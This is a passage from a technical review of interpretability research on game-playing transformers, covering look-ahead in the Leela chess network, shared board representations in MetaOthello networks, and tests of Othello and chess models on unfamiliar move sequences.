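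But in most puzzles, removing the weight caused a drop of less than 1.5, while patching the third move's landing square at layer 11 caused an average drop of 1.88. Other heads probably carry some of the same information. Cruz identified L13H3, in the next layer, as a candidate, and Sandmann and colleagues showed that it partly backs up L12H12. They tested puzzles in which patching had shown an effect at the third move's landing square and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the L12H12 weight pushed the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and removing the matching weight in L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%. When they instead removed each head's largest other weight, the figure was 7.5%. Patching or removing one head at a time therefore understates how much the network depends on the connection between the two squares.

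Information also flows out of the third move's landing square in other directions. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from reading its landing square. They left open the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other piece types, or blocking access to a random square, had little effect.

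Jenner and colleagues conclude that these heads help work out the consequences of the third move. But the test also blocks simpler information, such as whether the landing square is currently empty. A random square is a weak control because the current contents of most squares don't matter to the puzzle. Blocking the heads only from about layer 8 onwards would help, since simple facts about the current board should have spread by then.

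### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz extended the patching to lines of five and seven moves. The effects varied so much between puzzles that Cruz sorted the puzzles by where their moves land, giving each new landing square the next number. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and the third move goes elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

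The fifth move's landing square often matters too, and its effect follows roughly the same order as the third move's:

| Last three landing squares | Three-move line | Five-move line | Effect of patching the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent lands where the player just did, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All different | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Player lands where the opponent just did | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

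L12H12 behaves similarly. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information to the first move's landing square mainly from the fifth move's landing square, not the third's. Cruz concludes that the network handles the third, fifth and seventh moves with similar mechanisms, which depend on the pattern of landing squares rather than on how far ahead the move is. This holds only roughly. For example, the pattern wrongly predicts what L12H12 does in 12334 puzzles, and patching three-move 122 and 123 puzzles revealed no single head with a strong effect.

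The seventh move seems to be close to the limit. In about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, patching the seventh move's landing square had a small but measurable effect. Probes could find the square only slightly better in the trained network than in one with random weights.

Probes and patching give different results for the opponent's moves. In puzzles where all five moves land on different squares, probes predict the landing squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, peaking around layer 14. But patching those squares has no strong effect in any type of puzzle. The network may use this information indirectly, or it may store it in several places, so that replacing one vector changes little.

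Cruz also tested whether the network works on more than one line at a time. This required puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves at least 30% each and the continuation after each was predictable. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares. Roughly 600 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the published comparisons use groups of 36 to 111.

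For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. The softmax function explains much of this, because it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two moves start at 50% each, lowering B's logit by 1 raises A to 73% even if A's logit stays the same. Patching the landing square of B's *third* move often had the same effect, which is more informative because the network must have computed, in a single run, something about how both lines continue.

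Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result supports that, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. L12H12 carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, with no clear exchange between the two lines. Two separate calculations that each raise or lower the logit of their own first move would produce the same results.

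### How much depends on the choice of puzzles

The main results cover 2.5% of the original puzzles, which were already sharper than ordinary chess positions. In unfiltered puzzles, the effects were noisy and often small. Jenner and colleagues write that the mechanisms they found are "much less prevalent in random states". The average loss of 1.88 therefore applies to difficult, forcing positions that Leela solves and doesn't show how the network usually chooses a move.

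The filter also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. The moves usually share a square because the first player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The patching effects are much weaker when the two squares differ. In those puzzles, removing the single L12H12 weight has a smaller effect than removing all the others, so the head may do something else there.

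The choice of changed positions biases the results in the same direction. The procedure rejects changes that obviously spoil the first move, and the rest tend to spoil a later one, which makes the third move's landing square more likely to stand out. The bias doesn't invalidate the finding, since the relevant information could have stayed on the changed square or been spread over the board. But a different set of changes might make other squares look important.

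Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves, because they needed to know which line to look for. This restriction turned out to matter less than it might have. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that Leela fails even though the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer. They ranked the moves at each layer by applying the network's output stage to that layer's vectors, which shows the move it would choose if the calculation stopped there.

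Patching gave the same sequence of squares in the failed puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Sandmann and colleagues counted the third move's landing square as important if patching it had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares, which was the case in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching. The effect is therefore not a by-product of selecting puzzles the network solved. The failed puzzles also show that a calculation can influence the output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues trace the failures mainly to a preference for safe moves in the last layers. When they shifted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles.

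#### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

Jenner and colleagues describe their results as evidence of look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. A reader of their post objected that a network could produce the same results by recognising patterns. It might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work if the king stands on h8 and a rook can reach the edge of the board, unless an enemy piece guards h4 or can block the check. Patching h4 would hurt this network's prediction too, because it would need information about that square.

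Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between memorised patterns and a general algorithm, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle. The best evidence against narrow memorisation is that the same few attention heads matter in many different positions. Patching alone cannot settle the matter, because it shows only that the vector for h4 carries something the choice of move depends on. That could be "the rook will go to h4", or it could be "nothing stops a rook on h4 from giving check", which is a fact about the present board.

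### Storage on a square or passage through it

Patching a square measures whether later layers still need to read what differs in its vector, which isn't the same as measuring what the vector contains. Take a simplified version of the example, in which one piece of information, "h6 is blocked", travels along a single route. Layer 5 copies it from h6 to h4, and layer 13 copies it from h4 to g6. Patching would then give these results:

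| Patch made after layer | h6 | h4 | g6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Full effect | None | None |
| 5 to 12 | None | Full effect | None |
| 13 to 15 | None | None | Full effect |

The vector for h6 could contain information about the blocking piece at all 15 layers, and a probe could read it at any of them. Patching h6 would still have no effect after layer 5, because the information has already been copied to h4. The vector for h4 may also keep the information after layer 13, when patching it no longer matters. The real results show a similar pattern with more gradual changes, as one would expect if the information takes several routes at different layers. They trace the path of information that affects the output, so a smaller effect at one square doesn't show that the information has left it.

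There is some evidence that the third move's landing square holds information as well as passing it on, because its effect lasts for several layers. After a patch, the other 63 vectors still come from the original position, and attention could use them to restore what the patch removed. In Othello-GPT, the earlier columns restore the real board after an early substitution. In Leela, the restoration is at most partial at layer 11, so by then the network seems to rely on this square's vector more than on copies elsewhere. If the heads that follow piece movements work out consequences from this square, it supplies information to several calculations, including the choice of the first move.

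A more direct test would hold the vector for h4 fixed at its layer 8 value through layers 9 to 12 and let the rest of the network run. If the correct move kept its probability, h4 would already have held everything that later layers needed from it by layer 8. If the probability fell, the network would still have been sending new information to h4 after layer 8, and the large effect at layer 11 would partly reflect that information.

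## Moving board activations between games with different rules

A patch in Leela moves information between two positions that follow the same rules. For *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on two Othello-like games with different rules and tested whether a board stored for one game also works for the other. The input contains only the moves, not the name of the game. A network could store a separate board for each set of rules, or use one board for both and determine separately which rules apply.

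### The four games

One line of discs can show the differences. Black has a disc on G2, White has discs on G3, G4 and G5, and Black plays G6.

| Game | What happens to G3, G4 and G5 | Other differences from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Classic (ordinary Othello) | All three turn black | None |
| NoMidFlip | G3 and G5 turn black, G4 stays white | None |
| DelFlank | All three discs disappear | Different starting board and test for legal moves |
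| Iago | All three turn black | Scrambled names, so the move on G6 might appear as "B3" |

NoMidFlip flips only the two ends of an outflanked line. A line of one or two discs has no middle, so the game differs from ordinary Othello only for lines of three or more, and many move sequences are legal in both games. Once a middle disc stays unflipped, the legal moves can differ. Suppose White also has a disc on E4 and Black has one on F4. In ordinary Othello, White can answer with H4, which outflanks F4 and G4. In NoMidFlip, G4 is still white, so this line doesn't make H4 legal.

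DelFlank is much less like ordinary Othello. The starting discs are more spread out, and whether a move is legal depends on the neighbouring squares. Deleting discs also reopens squares, so a network can't find the empty squares just by collecting the moves played so far, which is how Othello-GPT finds them in its first layer.

Iago changes only the names of the squares. A fixed shuffle reassigns the 64 square tokens, so every ordinary game has a matching Iago game with the same boards but different tokens.

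The networks have the same number of layers and heads, and the same dimensions, as Othello-GPT, but their vocabulary adds a token for a forfeited turn. Each mixed network trained on 20 million ordinary games and 20 million games of one other kind.

### When a mixture of two boards is correct

If the moves so far are legal in both games, the best prediction combines the legal moves of both boards. Let $V(s,g)$ be the set of legal moves in game $g$ after the sequence $s$. The ideal probability of move $x$ is

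$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in V(s,g)]}{|V(s,g)|}, \qquad P(g \mid s) \propto \prod_k \frac{1}{|V(s_{<k},g)|}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the move is legal and 0 otherwise. The second formula gives each game's weight. Each move in a training game is drawn with equal probability from the legal moves, so a game with more legal moves is less likely to produce any particular sequence. If one game has 10 legal moves at every turn and the other has 20, each move doubles the odds in favour of the first game, and after 12 moves the odds are 4,096 to 1.

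In the experiments on a single game, a prediction that mixed two boards was a sign that an edit had only partly worked. Here it can be exactly right, so the researchers needed a score that compares the network's prediction $Q$ with the ideal mixture $P$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, U)}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $U$ gives every token the same probability. A perfect prediction scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. A network that confidently predicts the wrong moves scores below 0.

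### Editing a board with the other game's directions

Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each game to classify squares as mine, yours or empty. They then changed squares by adding directions from the other game's probe, using the same method as the single-square edits of Othello-GPT. These edits worked almost as well as edits with the game's own probe, so the later layers respond to much the same signal for "D4 is mine" under either set of rules.

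Networks don't always develop such a shared board. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) had earlier trained networks on one set of rules with two vocabularies, which they call languages. When the languages shared no tokens, a probe trained on one language labelled only 53% of squares correctly in the other, little better than the roughly 46% from labelling every square "empty". Accuracy rose to 82% with one shared token and 97% with two.

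Hua and colleagues found the same difference when they edited boards by gradient descent, using nonlinear probes. The table gives the average number of errors per edit. Without any edit, the average is 2.68.

| Probe used for the edit | Network without a shared board | Network with a shared board |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same language | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Trained on the other language | 2.75 | 0.20 |

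The 2.75 result shows that a cross-game edit can fail completely, so the success of such edits in the *MetaOthello* networks is informative. Their success with NoMidFlip is less surprising than it may seem, however, because ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip use the same token for every square, and two shared tokens were enough to align the boards in the simplest bilingual networks.

A network can also share a board between languages without sharing everything it learns. Hua and colleagues took networks with well-aligned boards and trained them further on a wider range of games in only one language. Predictions improved in that language and got worse in the other. Both improved only in networks that had learned to give their predictions in a single common vocabulary. One explanation is that separate parts of the network use the shared board to choose each language's tokens, and further training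 on one language improves only the part for that language.

#### Where the directions differ

The directions for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip are similar. Those for "empty" nearly coincide, as one would expect, because a move fills its square permanently in both games. The "mine" and "yours" directions differ more on squares where the two sets of rules often give different results.

Chawla and colleagues measured this by taking sequences that are legal in both games and calculating how often each square's state differs between the two boards. This frequency explains 35% of the variation across squares in how similar the two games' directions are at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. They also compared the planes that each game's "mine" and "yours" directions span for each square. At every layer, the frequency explains between 70% and 89% of the variation in the angle between the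 two games' planes. The network seems to represent the games separately mainly for squares whose states often differ between them.

An edit can still work when the two games' directions for a square differ slightly. If the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, an edit along one moves the activation 80% as far along the other, and making the edit 25% stronger makes up the difference.

### One rotation from ordinary names to scrambled ones

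For Iago, the researchers transformed the whole activation instead of adding a direction for one square. They looked for a single matrix $\Omega$ that turns the activations of an ordinary game into those of its Iago twin.

To fit such a matrix, put the ordinary activations into the rows of $A$ and the matching Iago activations into the same rows of $B$. Then solve

$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert AR - B \rVert_F, \qquad A^{\top}B = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\Rightarrow\; \Omega = UV^{\top}$$

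The first formula minimizes the total squared distance between the transformed rows and their targets. The condition $R^{\top}R = I$ allows only rotations and reflections. The singular value decomposition splits $A^{\top}B$ into two such matrices and a set of stretches $\Sigma$. Dropping $\Sigma$ and multiplying the two remaining matrices gives the solution.

Two pairs of activations in two dimensions are enough for an example:

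$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a quarter turn. It sends $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(-1, 0)$, as required. It also predicts results for activations not used in the fit, for example that $(3, 1)$ should become $(-1, 3)$.

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't delete information, strengthen a weak signal or compute which discs flip. If a rotated ordinary activation behaves like an Iago activation, the network must already have computed the same things for both games and stored them in the same arrangement, up to a rotation.

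To test this, Chawla and colleagues ran the network on an ordinary game, multiplied the activations at one layer by $\Omega$, and let the remaining layers finish. They then scored the predictions against the legal moves under Iago's names. Without the rotation, $\alpha$ was −2.9. On a board with 10 legal moves, that means a typical probability of about 0.006% per legal move, compared with 10% in a perfect prediction. When they applied the rotation at any one layer from 1 to 7, using the same matrix each time, the score was close to that of a normal Iago game, however many moves had come before.

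The result also affects how to interpret *mOthello*. A probe measures activations only along fixed directions, so a probe trained on one language would fail on the other if the network stored the same board along different directions. The 53% therefore doesn't prove that those networks computed two unrelated boards. Fitting a rotation between the activations for the two languages would show whether the boards match.

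#### What the rotation leaves in place

The rotation avoids several weaknesses of a vector built from a probe. It keeps the move history, the player to move and anything else in the activation, and the result should be close to a vector that a real Iago game produces. However, it leaves the same discs on the same squares and changes only their names. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the format in which the network stores its board than about whether the network can take in a different board.

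The success at layer 1 makes most sense if the rotation acts on every column. If it changed only the last one, the heads in layers 2 to 6 would copy information from earlier columns that still used the ordinary names. In Othello-GPT, this copying makes early whole-board substitutions revert to the real game. Rotating all the columns at one layer leaves no unrotated activations for later heads to copy. This suggests that the substitutions revert because the replacement is incomplete, not because early layers can't be patched.

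#### Why layer 8 is different

At layer 8, the rotation works well for the first prediction of a game and then gets steadily worse. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the lack of later layers. When the rotation is applied at layer 7 or earlier, the rest of the network computes from the rotated activations, but only the unembedding follows layer 8, so a rotation there merely relabels the output. Early in a game, this is close to translating one token into another. Later, the activation contains more structure that the network computed under the ordinary names, and a single rotation at the end cannot redo that computation.

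This explanation is incomplete. The prediction depends only on the last column's vector after layer 8. If the rotation turned that vector exactly into the one from the Iago twin, the output would be exactly right, whatever the earlier layers did. The score must therefore fall because the rotation fits layer 8 less accurately, especially late in a game. The researchers also note that a rotation fitted to all layers together suits the more specialised late layers less well.

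The absence of later layers still matters because five more layers can correct a small error after a rotation at layer 3, while an error at layer 8 goes straight into the logits. A rotation fitted only to layer 8 would show how much each factor contributes. If it worked throughout the game, the shared matrix would be the problem. If it also failed, no rotation could match the two games' final activations, perhaps because the angles between the output directions differ under the two sets of names.

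### Choosing the rules at layer 5

An Iago game and its twin always have the same board, but ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip can produce different boards from the same list of moves. When they do, the network has to weight one board against the other.

Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to read the ideal weight $P(g \mid s)$ from each layer. Some moves are more common in one game than the other at a given stage, so a classifier can guess the game from the list of moves alone. Probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than such a classifier, while probes on layers 5 to 8 were about 90% accurate. When they added a move that only ordinary Othello allows, the estimated probability of NoMidFlip fell towards zero most reliably at layers 5 and 6, though less reliably in long games.

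To test whether later layers use this information, they added the difference between the probe's directions for the two games:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(\mu_{\text{NoMidFlip}} - \mu_{\text{Classic}})$$

Patching the board activations at layer 5 made moves that fit NoMidFlip clearly more likely, but patching them at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8 had little effect. The probe can still read the game at layers 6 to 8, so here again information stays readable after the network has mostly finished using it.

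The researchers further narrowed the mechanism to a path from the layer 4 MLP through a single attention head in layer 5. Without intervention, the ordinary game's share of the prediction was 0.48. Steering the path in one direction raised this share to 0.68, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.01.

Suppose each game has 10 legal moves and they have eight in common. An ideal mixture with these shares would give the following probabilities:

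| Ordinary game's share | Each move legal in both | Each move legal only in ordinary Othello | Each move legal only in NoMidFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 10% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.68 | 10% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

At 0.01, the prediction fits the NoMidFlip board almost perfectly, while at 0.68 it is still a mixture. In log odds, steering towards NoMidFlip has more than five times the effect of steering towards ordinary Othello. The path can therefore almost remove ordinary Othello from the prediction, but not NoMidFlip, so some evidence for NoMidFlip probably reaches the output by another route.

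The game's identity appears suddenly at layer 5, which would fit a path through an attention head. An MLP works on one column at a time, so the MLP in layer 4 can mark evidence for either game only in the column where that evidence occurs. An attention head in layer 5 can then collect these marks from many columns into the last one.

#### The boards stay as they were

Steering at layer 5 changed the predictions but hardly changed the stored boards. In later layers, probes for the NoMidFlip board were about as accurate as before, even on squares where the two games' boards differ. The steering therefore seems to change which information is used by layers 6 to 8 rather than the contents of the board.

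For this to work, the activation must contain some information about both boards. The NoMidFlip probes recover part of what is specific to that game. On squares where the NoMidFlip board differs from the ordinary one, the layer 5 probe is the most accurate at every stage, although its accuracy falls as the game goes on.

This is hard to reconcile with the edits, which suggested that the games share one board. If "mine" and "yours" had exactly the same directions in both games, one probe could not read G4 as black while the other read it as white. Chawla and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, but suggest that nonlinear mechanisms, which their linear probes cannot detect, may be involved. Averaging may be a simpler explanation for part of it. The two boards agree on most squares, so an average over many edits mostly tests what the games share, and a small separate signal for the disputed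 squares would barely affect it. Editing only squares where the boards differ, and scoring each game's moves separately, would be a stricter test.

### Sequences that one game almost never produces

DelFlank and ordinary Othello also share legal sequences, some at least 50 moves long. But DelFlank usually allows many more moves, so a random DelFlank game soon includes one that ordinary Othello forbids. Out of 20 million DelFlank games, the expected number still legal in ordinary Othello is about 19,500 at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most about one beyond move 12.

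In training, longer shared sequences therefore come from ordinary Othello games and almost never from DelFlank games. The best prediction treats such a sequence as ordinary Othello, and a second board would almost never reduce the training error. Other tests on unfamiliar inputs differ because no part of the training data supplies the right answer.

The network appears to keep only the useful board, which here is the ordinary one. At layer 5, probes for the ordinary board labelled about 99% of squares correctly on these sequences. The DelFlank probes were right on only 67%, although they were highly accurate on random DelFlank games. Even the 67% may not be evidence that the network represents the DelFlank board, because the two boards agree on some squares and a probe could label those correctly from the ordinary board alone. The right baseline would be the share of squares on which the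 boards agree.

Steering towards DelFlank at layer 5, the layer that worked for NoMidFlip, had essentially no effect. Steering at layers 2 and 3 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank's legal moves. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible improvement, the effect was about 0.75 early in the game and fell to about 0.3 by move 30.

Early steering also changed the stored board. It raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67.1% to as much as 77.4%, about a third of the way to the 99% for the ordinary board. In the NoMidFlip network, steering changed the predictions without improving the stored board, so the two networks seem to select between rules in different ways. The NoMidFlip network has information about both boards by layer 5 and can still change the weight of each. In the DelFlank network, layer 5 contains almost nothing but the ordinary board, so the selection has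 to happen earlier, while the network is still computing which discs are on which squares.

Baldwin's edit of the player to move worked in much the same way. A small change to an early activation affected many squares once later layers used it to complete the board.

#### Rarity or different rules

The layer where steering works best therefore moved from 5 to 2 or 3, and the rarity of the sequences is a natural explanation. Carrying a second board through to layer 5 is of little use to a network that almost never needs one. The fading effect of steering is also consistent with this explanation, since shared sequences become rarer under DelFlank with every move.

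But rarity is not the only difference. DelFlank also has its own starting board, its own test for legal moves, and discs that disappear. A network could share fewer steps between the two games when building the board, so it might have to select one game's rules early even if both games produced the sequence equally often. NoMidFlip differs from ordinary Othello only in the middle of long lines, so the network can select the rules later.

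The training set-up can't separate these explanations. Every mixture contained equal numbers of games, and the researchers used the same architecture for every network and trained each one only once. In another run, the choice might occur in a different head or layer, and in a deeper network, steering might work across a wider range of layers.

Unequal mixtures of ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip would test the effect of rarity without changing the rules. For example, with 10,000 ordinary games for every NoMidFlip game, shared sequences would rarely come from NoMidFlip. If steering then worked at layers 2 and 3 but no longer at layer 5, rarity alone would be enough to move the choice. If it still worked at layer 5, the difference between the rules would be the likelier cause.

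## Behaviour on boards and move sequences outside the training data

Unlike a network trained on a single game, a network trained on two can process a sequence that is rare in one game as an ordinary sequence from the other. The board, the activation or the list of moves can be unfamiliar even when the other two are familiar.

| Test | Board | Activation | List of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning C6 black just after White played there | No game can reach it | Edited | Ordinary |
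| Whole-board substitution | Comes from a real game | Unlike any the network computes | Ordinary |
| Random legal moves given to a network trained on championship games | Reachable | Computed by the network itself | Unlike the training games |

Othello-GPT's predictions mostly fitted the new board in the first two tests, but neither result shows what happens when the moves themselves are strange.

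### From moves to a board, and from a board to moves

A network that uses a stored board has to work out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board. Write $\hat U$ and $\hat V$ for the network's versions of these two steps:

$$\text{normal run: } \hat V\big(\hat U(m_1,\dots,m_k)\big), \qquad \text{whole-board substitution: } \hat V(B')$$

The substitution tests only $\hat V$, because it supplies the board $B'$ instead of making the network work it out from a list of moves. The real game can still interfere through the earlier columns. A strange move sequence tests both whether the network can work out the board and whether it can find the legal moves on it. Suppose a network finds the legal moves on any board but tracks flips correctly only in the kinds of games that good players play. It would pass every substitution test, but a few random moves could leave it predicting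 moves for the wrong board.

A network can predict a legal move even when it has the board wrong, because different boards can have the same legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks that first learned to predict moves in a million Othello games and then learned to output the board. Mamba networks, an alternative to transformers, struggled to recover the full board, but their errors left the set of legal moves unchanged. Such errors could still matter a few moves later.

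### Othello games of an unfamiliar kind

Good predictions on new games are weak evidence of robustness if the new games resemble the old ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar board features. This extends earlier findings to more kinds of network, but the test games came from the same collections as the training games.

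Li and colleagues' network trained without any games opening with C5 had an error rate of 0.02% on the test games. Even if only a quarter of those games opened with C5 and all the errors fell in that quarter, the error rate there would be 0.08%.

These games are only mildly unusual, however. C5 still occurs later in many training games, so the network has learned the move's effects. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that games with other openings can reach many of the same boards, so an unusual first move can soon lead to ordinary positions.

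Baldwin's corner-biased network was given games that differed in style from its training games throughout. In its training games, players chose the legal move nearest their favourite corner 80% of the time and a random legal move the other 20%. With ten legal moves, each move other than the one nearest the corner has a 2% chance of being played, compared with 10% in unbiased play. Ten such moves in a row are therefore about ten million times less likely than in unbiased games, and the network trained on only 5 million games.

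The network's moves were legal in 99.8% of positions from biased games and 98.6% of positions from unbiased ones. Baldwin's other network, which trained on the same number of unbiased games, reached 99.8% on unbiased games. The unfamiliar style multiplied the error rate by about seven, from 0.2% to 1.4%. Most of what the network learned about the rules carried over, but if errors were independent, a network that is right 98.6% of the time would play all 60 moves of a game legally only 43% of the time.

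### Equal boards and forced detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the two original Othello-GPT networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Their first test, which they call sequence compression, checks whether a network treats two games alike if they reach the same board:

1. Simulate 1,000 random games and pick a board that at least two of them reached.
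2. Give the network the first list of moves and let it finish the game 30 times, using only moves with a probability above 1%.
3. Check whether each of these moves also has a probability above 1% when the game starts from the second list.
4. Score 1 if every move passes and 0 if any move fails.

A second test, sequence distinction, compares two different boards after the same number of moves. Some continuations are legal on the first board but not on the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts for the first board and rejects for the second. Precision is the share of all continuations the network separates this way that are in fact legal only on the first board.

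| Training games | Equal boards treated alike | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network does almost perfectly. This is good evidence that it computes the same board from different move orders, at least early in the game, where most of the shared boards will be.

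The championship network's score of 0.00 is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the test for relying on an arbitrary probability threshold, and the problem is worse for networks that imitate people. A network trained on random games typically gives legal moves probabilities around 10% and illegal ones probabilities close to zero, so few moves fall near the 1% threshold. A network trained on championship games gives many legal but weak moves probabilities near or below 1%. Thirty continuations of 50 moves give it 1,500 chances to fail. If each move had only a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold, the network would pass about one test in 1,800.

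The low recall has a similar explanation. A network can reject a legal move because good players avoid it. Move order may also reveal something about the players, such as which openings they have studied. A network that predicts players' moves well could therefore make different predictions for the same board, depending on the order of the moves that led to it.

#### Replacing moves during a game

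In the detour test, the network plays out a game, but with a fixed probability the researchers replace its move with another legal one, either a random move or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The test doesn't need a threshold. The table shows the percentage of games that stayed legal to the end.

| Chance of replacing each move | Championship network, random detours | Championship network, least likely moves | Random-game network, random detours | Random-game network, least likely moves |
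|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the championship network "fails immediately". At a 1% replacement rate, 66% of games stayed legal, but a 60-move game has a 55% chance of containing no replacement, so most of those legal games were probably undisturbed. Of the games with at least one replacement, only about a quarter to a third stayed legal.

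However, these figures count whole games, and a single illegal move makes a game a failure. If errors are independent, a 5% success rate over the 54 or so moves the network chooses means an error rate of about 5.4% per move. This is close to the 5.17% that Li and colleagues measured for the championship network on held-out games. The 100% score without detours is therefore the result that needs explaining. The network probably does so well there because its own top-ranked moves keep it in familiar lines of play.

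When half the moves are random, a survival rate of 1% over 30 moves corresponds to an error rate of roughly 14% per move. By comparison, an untrained network's top move is illegal 93% of the time. The championship network therefore seems to keep track of much of the board in unfamiliar games, but it makes enough mistakes to play an illegal move in most of them.

The championship network also trained on far fewer games than the random-game network, so differences between the two could come from the kind of game, the number of games, or both.

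Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, tested networks trained on real Othello and chess games on random legal moves. From the last layer's attention, they inferred which earlier moves had made later ones possible, for example by flipping a disc that a later move needed. The networks were more likely to predict a legal move when these dependencies were clear from the attention pattern. This is consistent with the idea that errors start when the network works out the board from the moves. But an unfamiliar sequence could blur the attention pattern and also cause the error, without one leading to the other.

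### Chess games against an adversary

Chess allows a better comparison of training data, because Balogh and Jelasity trained networks of the same design on different numbers and kinds of games. The networks trained on the largest datasets make legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on new games of the kind they were trained on. To look for failures, Balogh and Jelasity had each network play Black against an opponent that always makes legal moves, starting each game with ten moves from a training game. The network fails if it makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

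For networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, the failure rates against an opponent who moves at random were:

| Training games | Games with a failure (%) |
|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4 |
| 2 million random | 85.4 |
| 10 million random | 67.3 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3 |
| 8 million by chess engines | 14.9 |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 10.7 |

More data helps with both kinds of game. Random training games do not make chess networks more robust here, which seems to contradict the Othello results. Part of the difference comes from game length. Games averaged 107 moves with the network trained on 10 million random games, but only 50 with the Lichess network. A network that imitates good play can presumably checkmate a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

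The Lichess network also had the advantage of starting from ordinary human openings. Balogh and Jelasity removed this advantage by starting with random legal moves. They also used a stronger opponent, which looks one move ahead and picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely.

| Start of the game | Failures against a random opponent (%) | Failures against the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
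| Ten moves from a training game | 10.7 | about 39 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 86.4 |

The network fails more often after longer random openings. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that it has not learned the true rules for how moves change the board. Their results show that the network does not follow the rules in every position, but it may still follow them in most. If the network makes 25 moves in a game, an error rate of 2.7% per move would cause it to fail in about half the games. The adversary's results are even less representative of typical behaviour, because the adversary searches for positions where the network is weakest.

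#### Which step fails

The network can fail when it stores the board or when it computes a move from it. If it has stored the wrong board, its illegal move may be legal on that board. If the move is illegal even on the stored board, the error must have occurred after the board was stored, or the network must have computed the move without using the board.

Balogh and Jelasity compared the networks' illegal moves with the board decoded by a linear probe on the last layer, using an opponent that picks the moves most likely to confuse the probe. In networks trained for next-token prediction, 31% to 39% of the illegal moves were legal on the probe's board when the training set had 500,000 games, and 14% to 19% when it had 8 million or more. One sentence in the paper describes these figures the other way round, but the caption and the argument both fit this reading. A wrong stored board could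 therefore explain at most a minority of the failures, and a smaller share in the networks with more training data.

The types of error support the same conclusion. Only moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly suggest that the network has the board wrong. In all the networks, the most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or could not move because of a check, and rule violations such as jumping over another piece or castling illegally. A network can make these mistakes even when it has every piece in the right place, though a misplaced piece elsewhere on the board can also cause them.

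This comparison is limited because the probe reads the last layer, which could contain a correct board even if the model used a faulty one in the middle layers to choose the move. Repeating the comparison with probes on the layers where edits work best would be more informative.

### Strange boards without a list of moves

Giving a network the board as its input is one way to isolate the second step without patching. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the best move from a text description of a chess position. The chess engine Stockfish supplied the best moves for training. The set-up does not prevent the network from choosing an illegal move.

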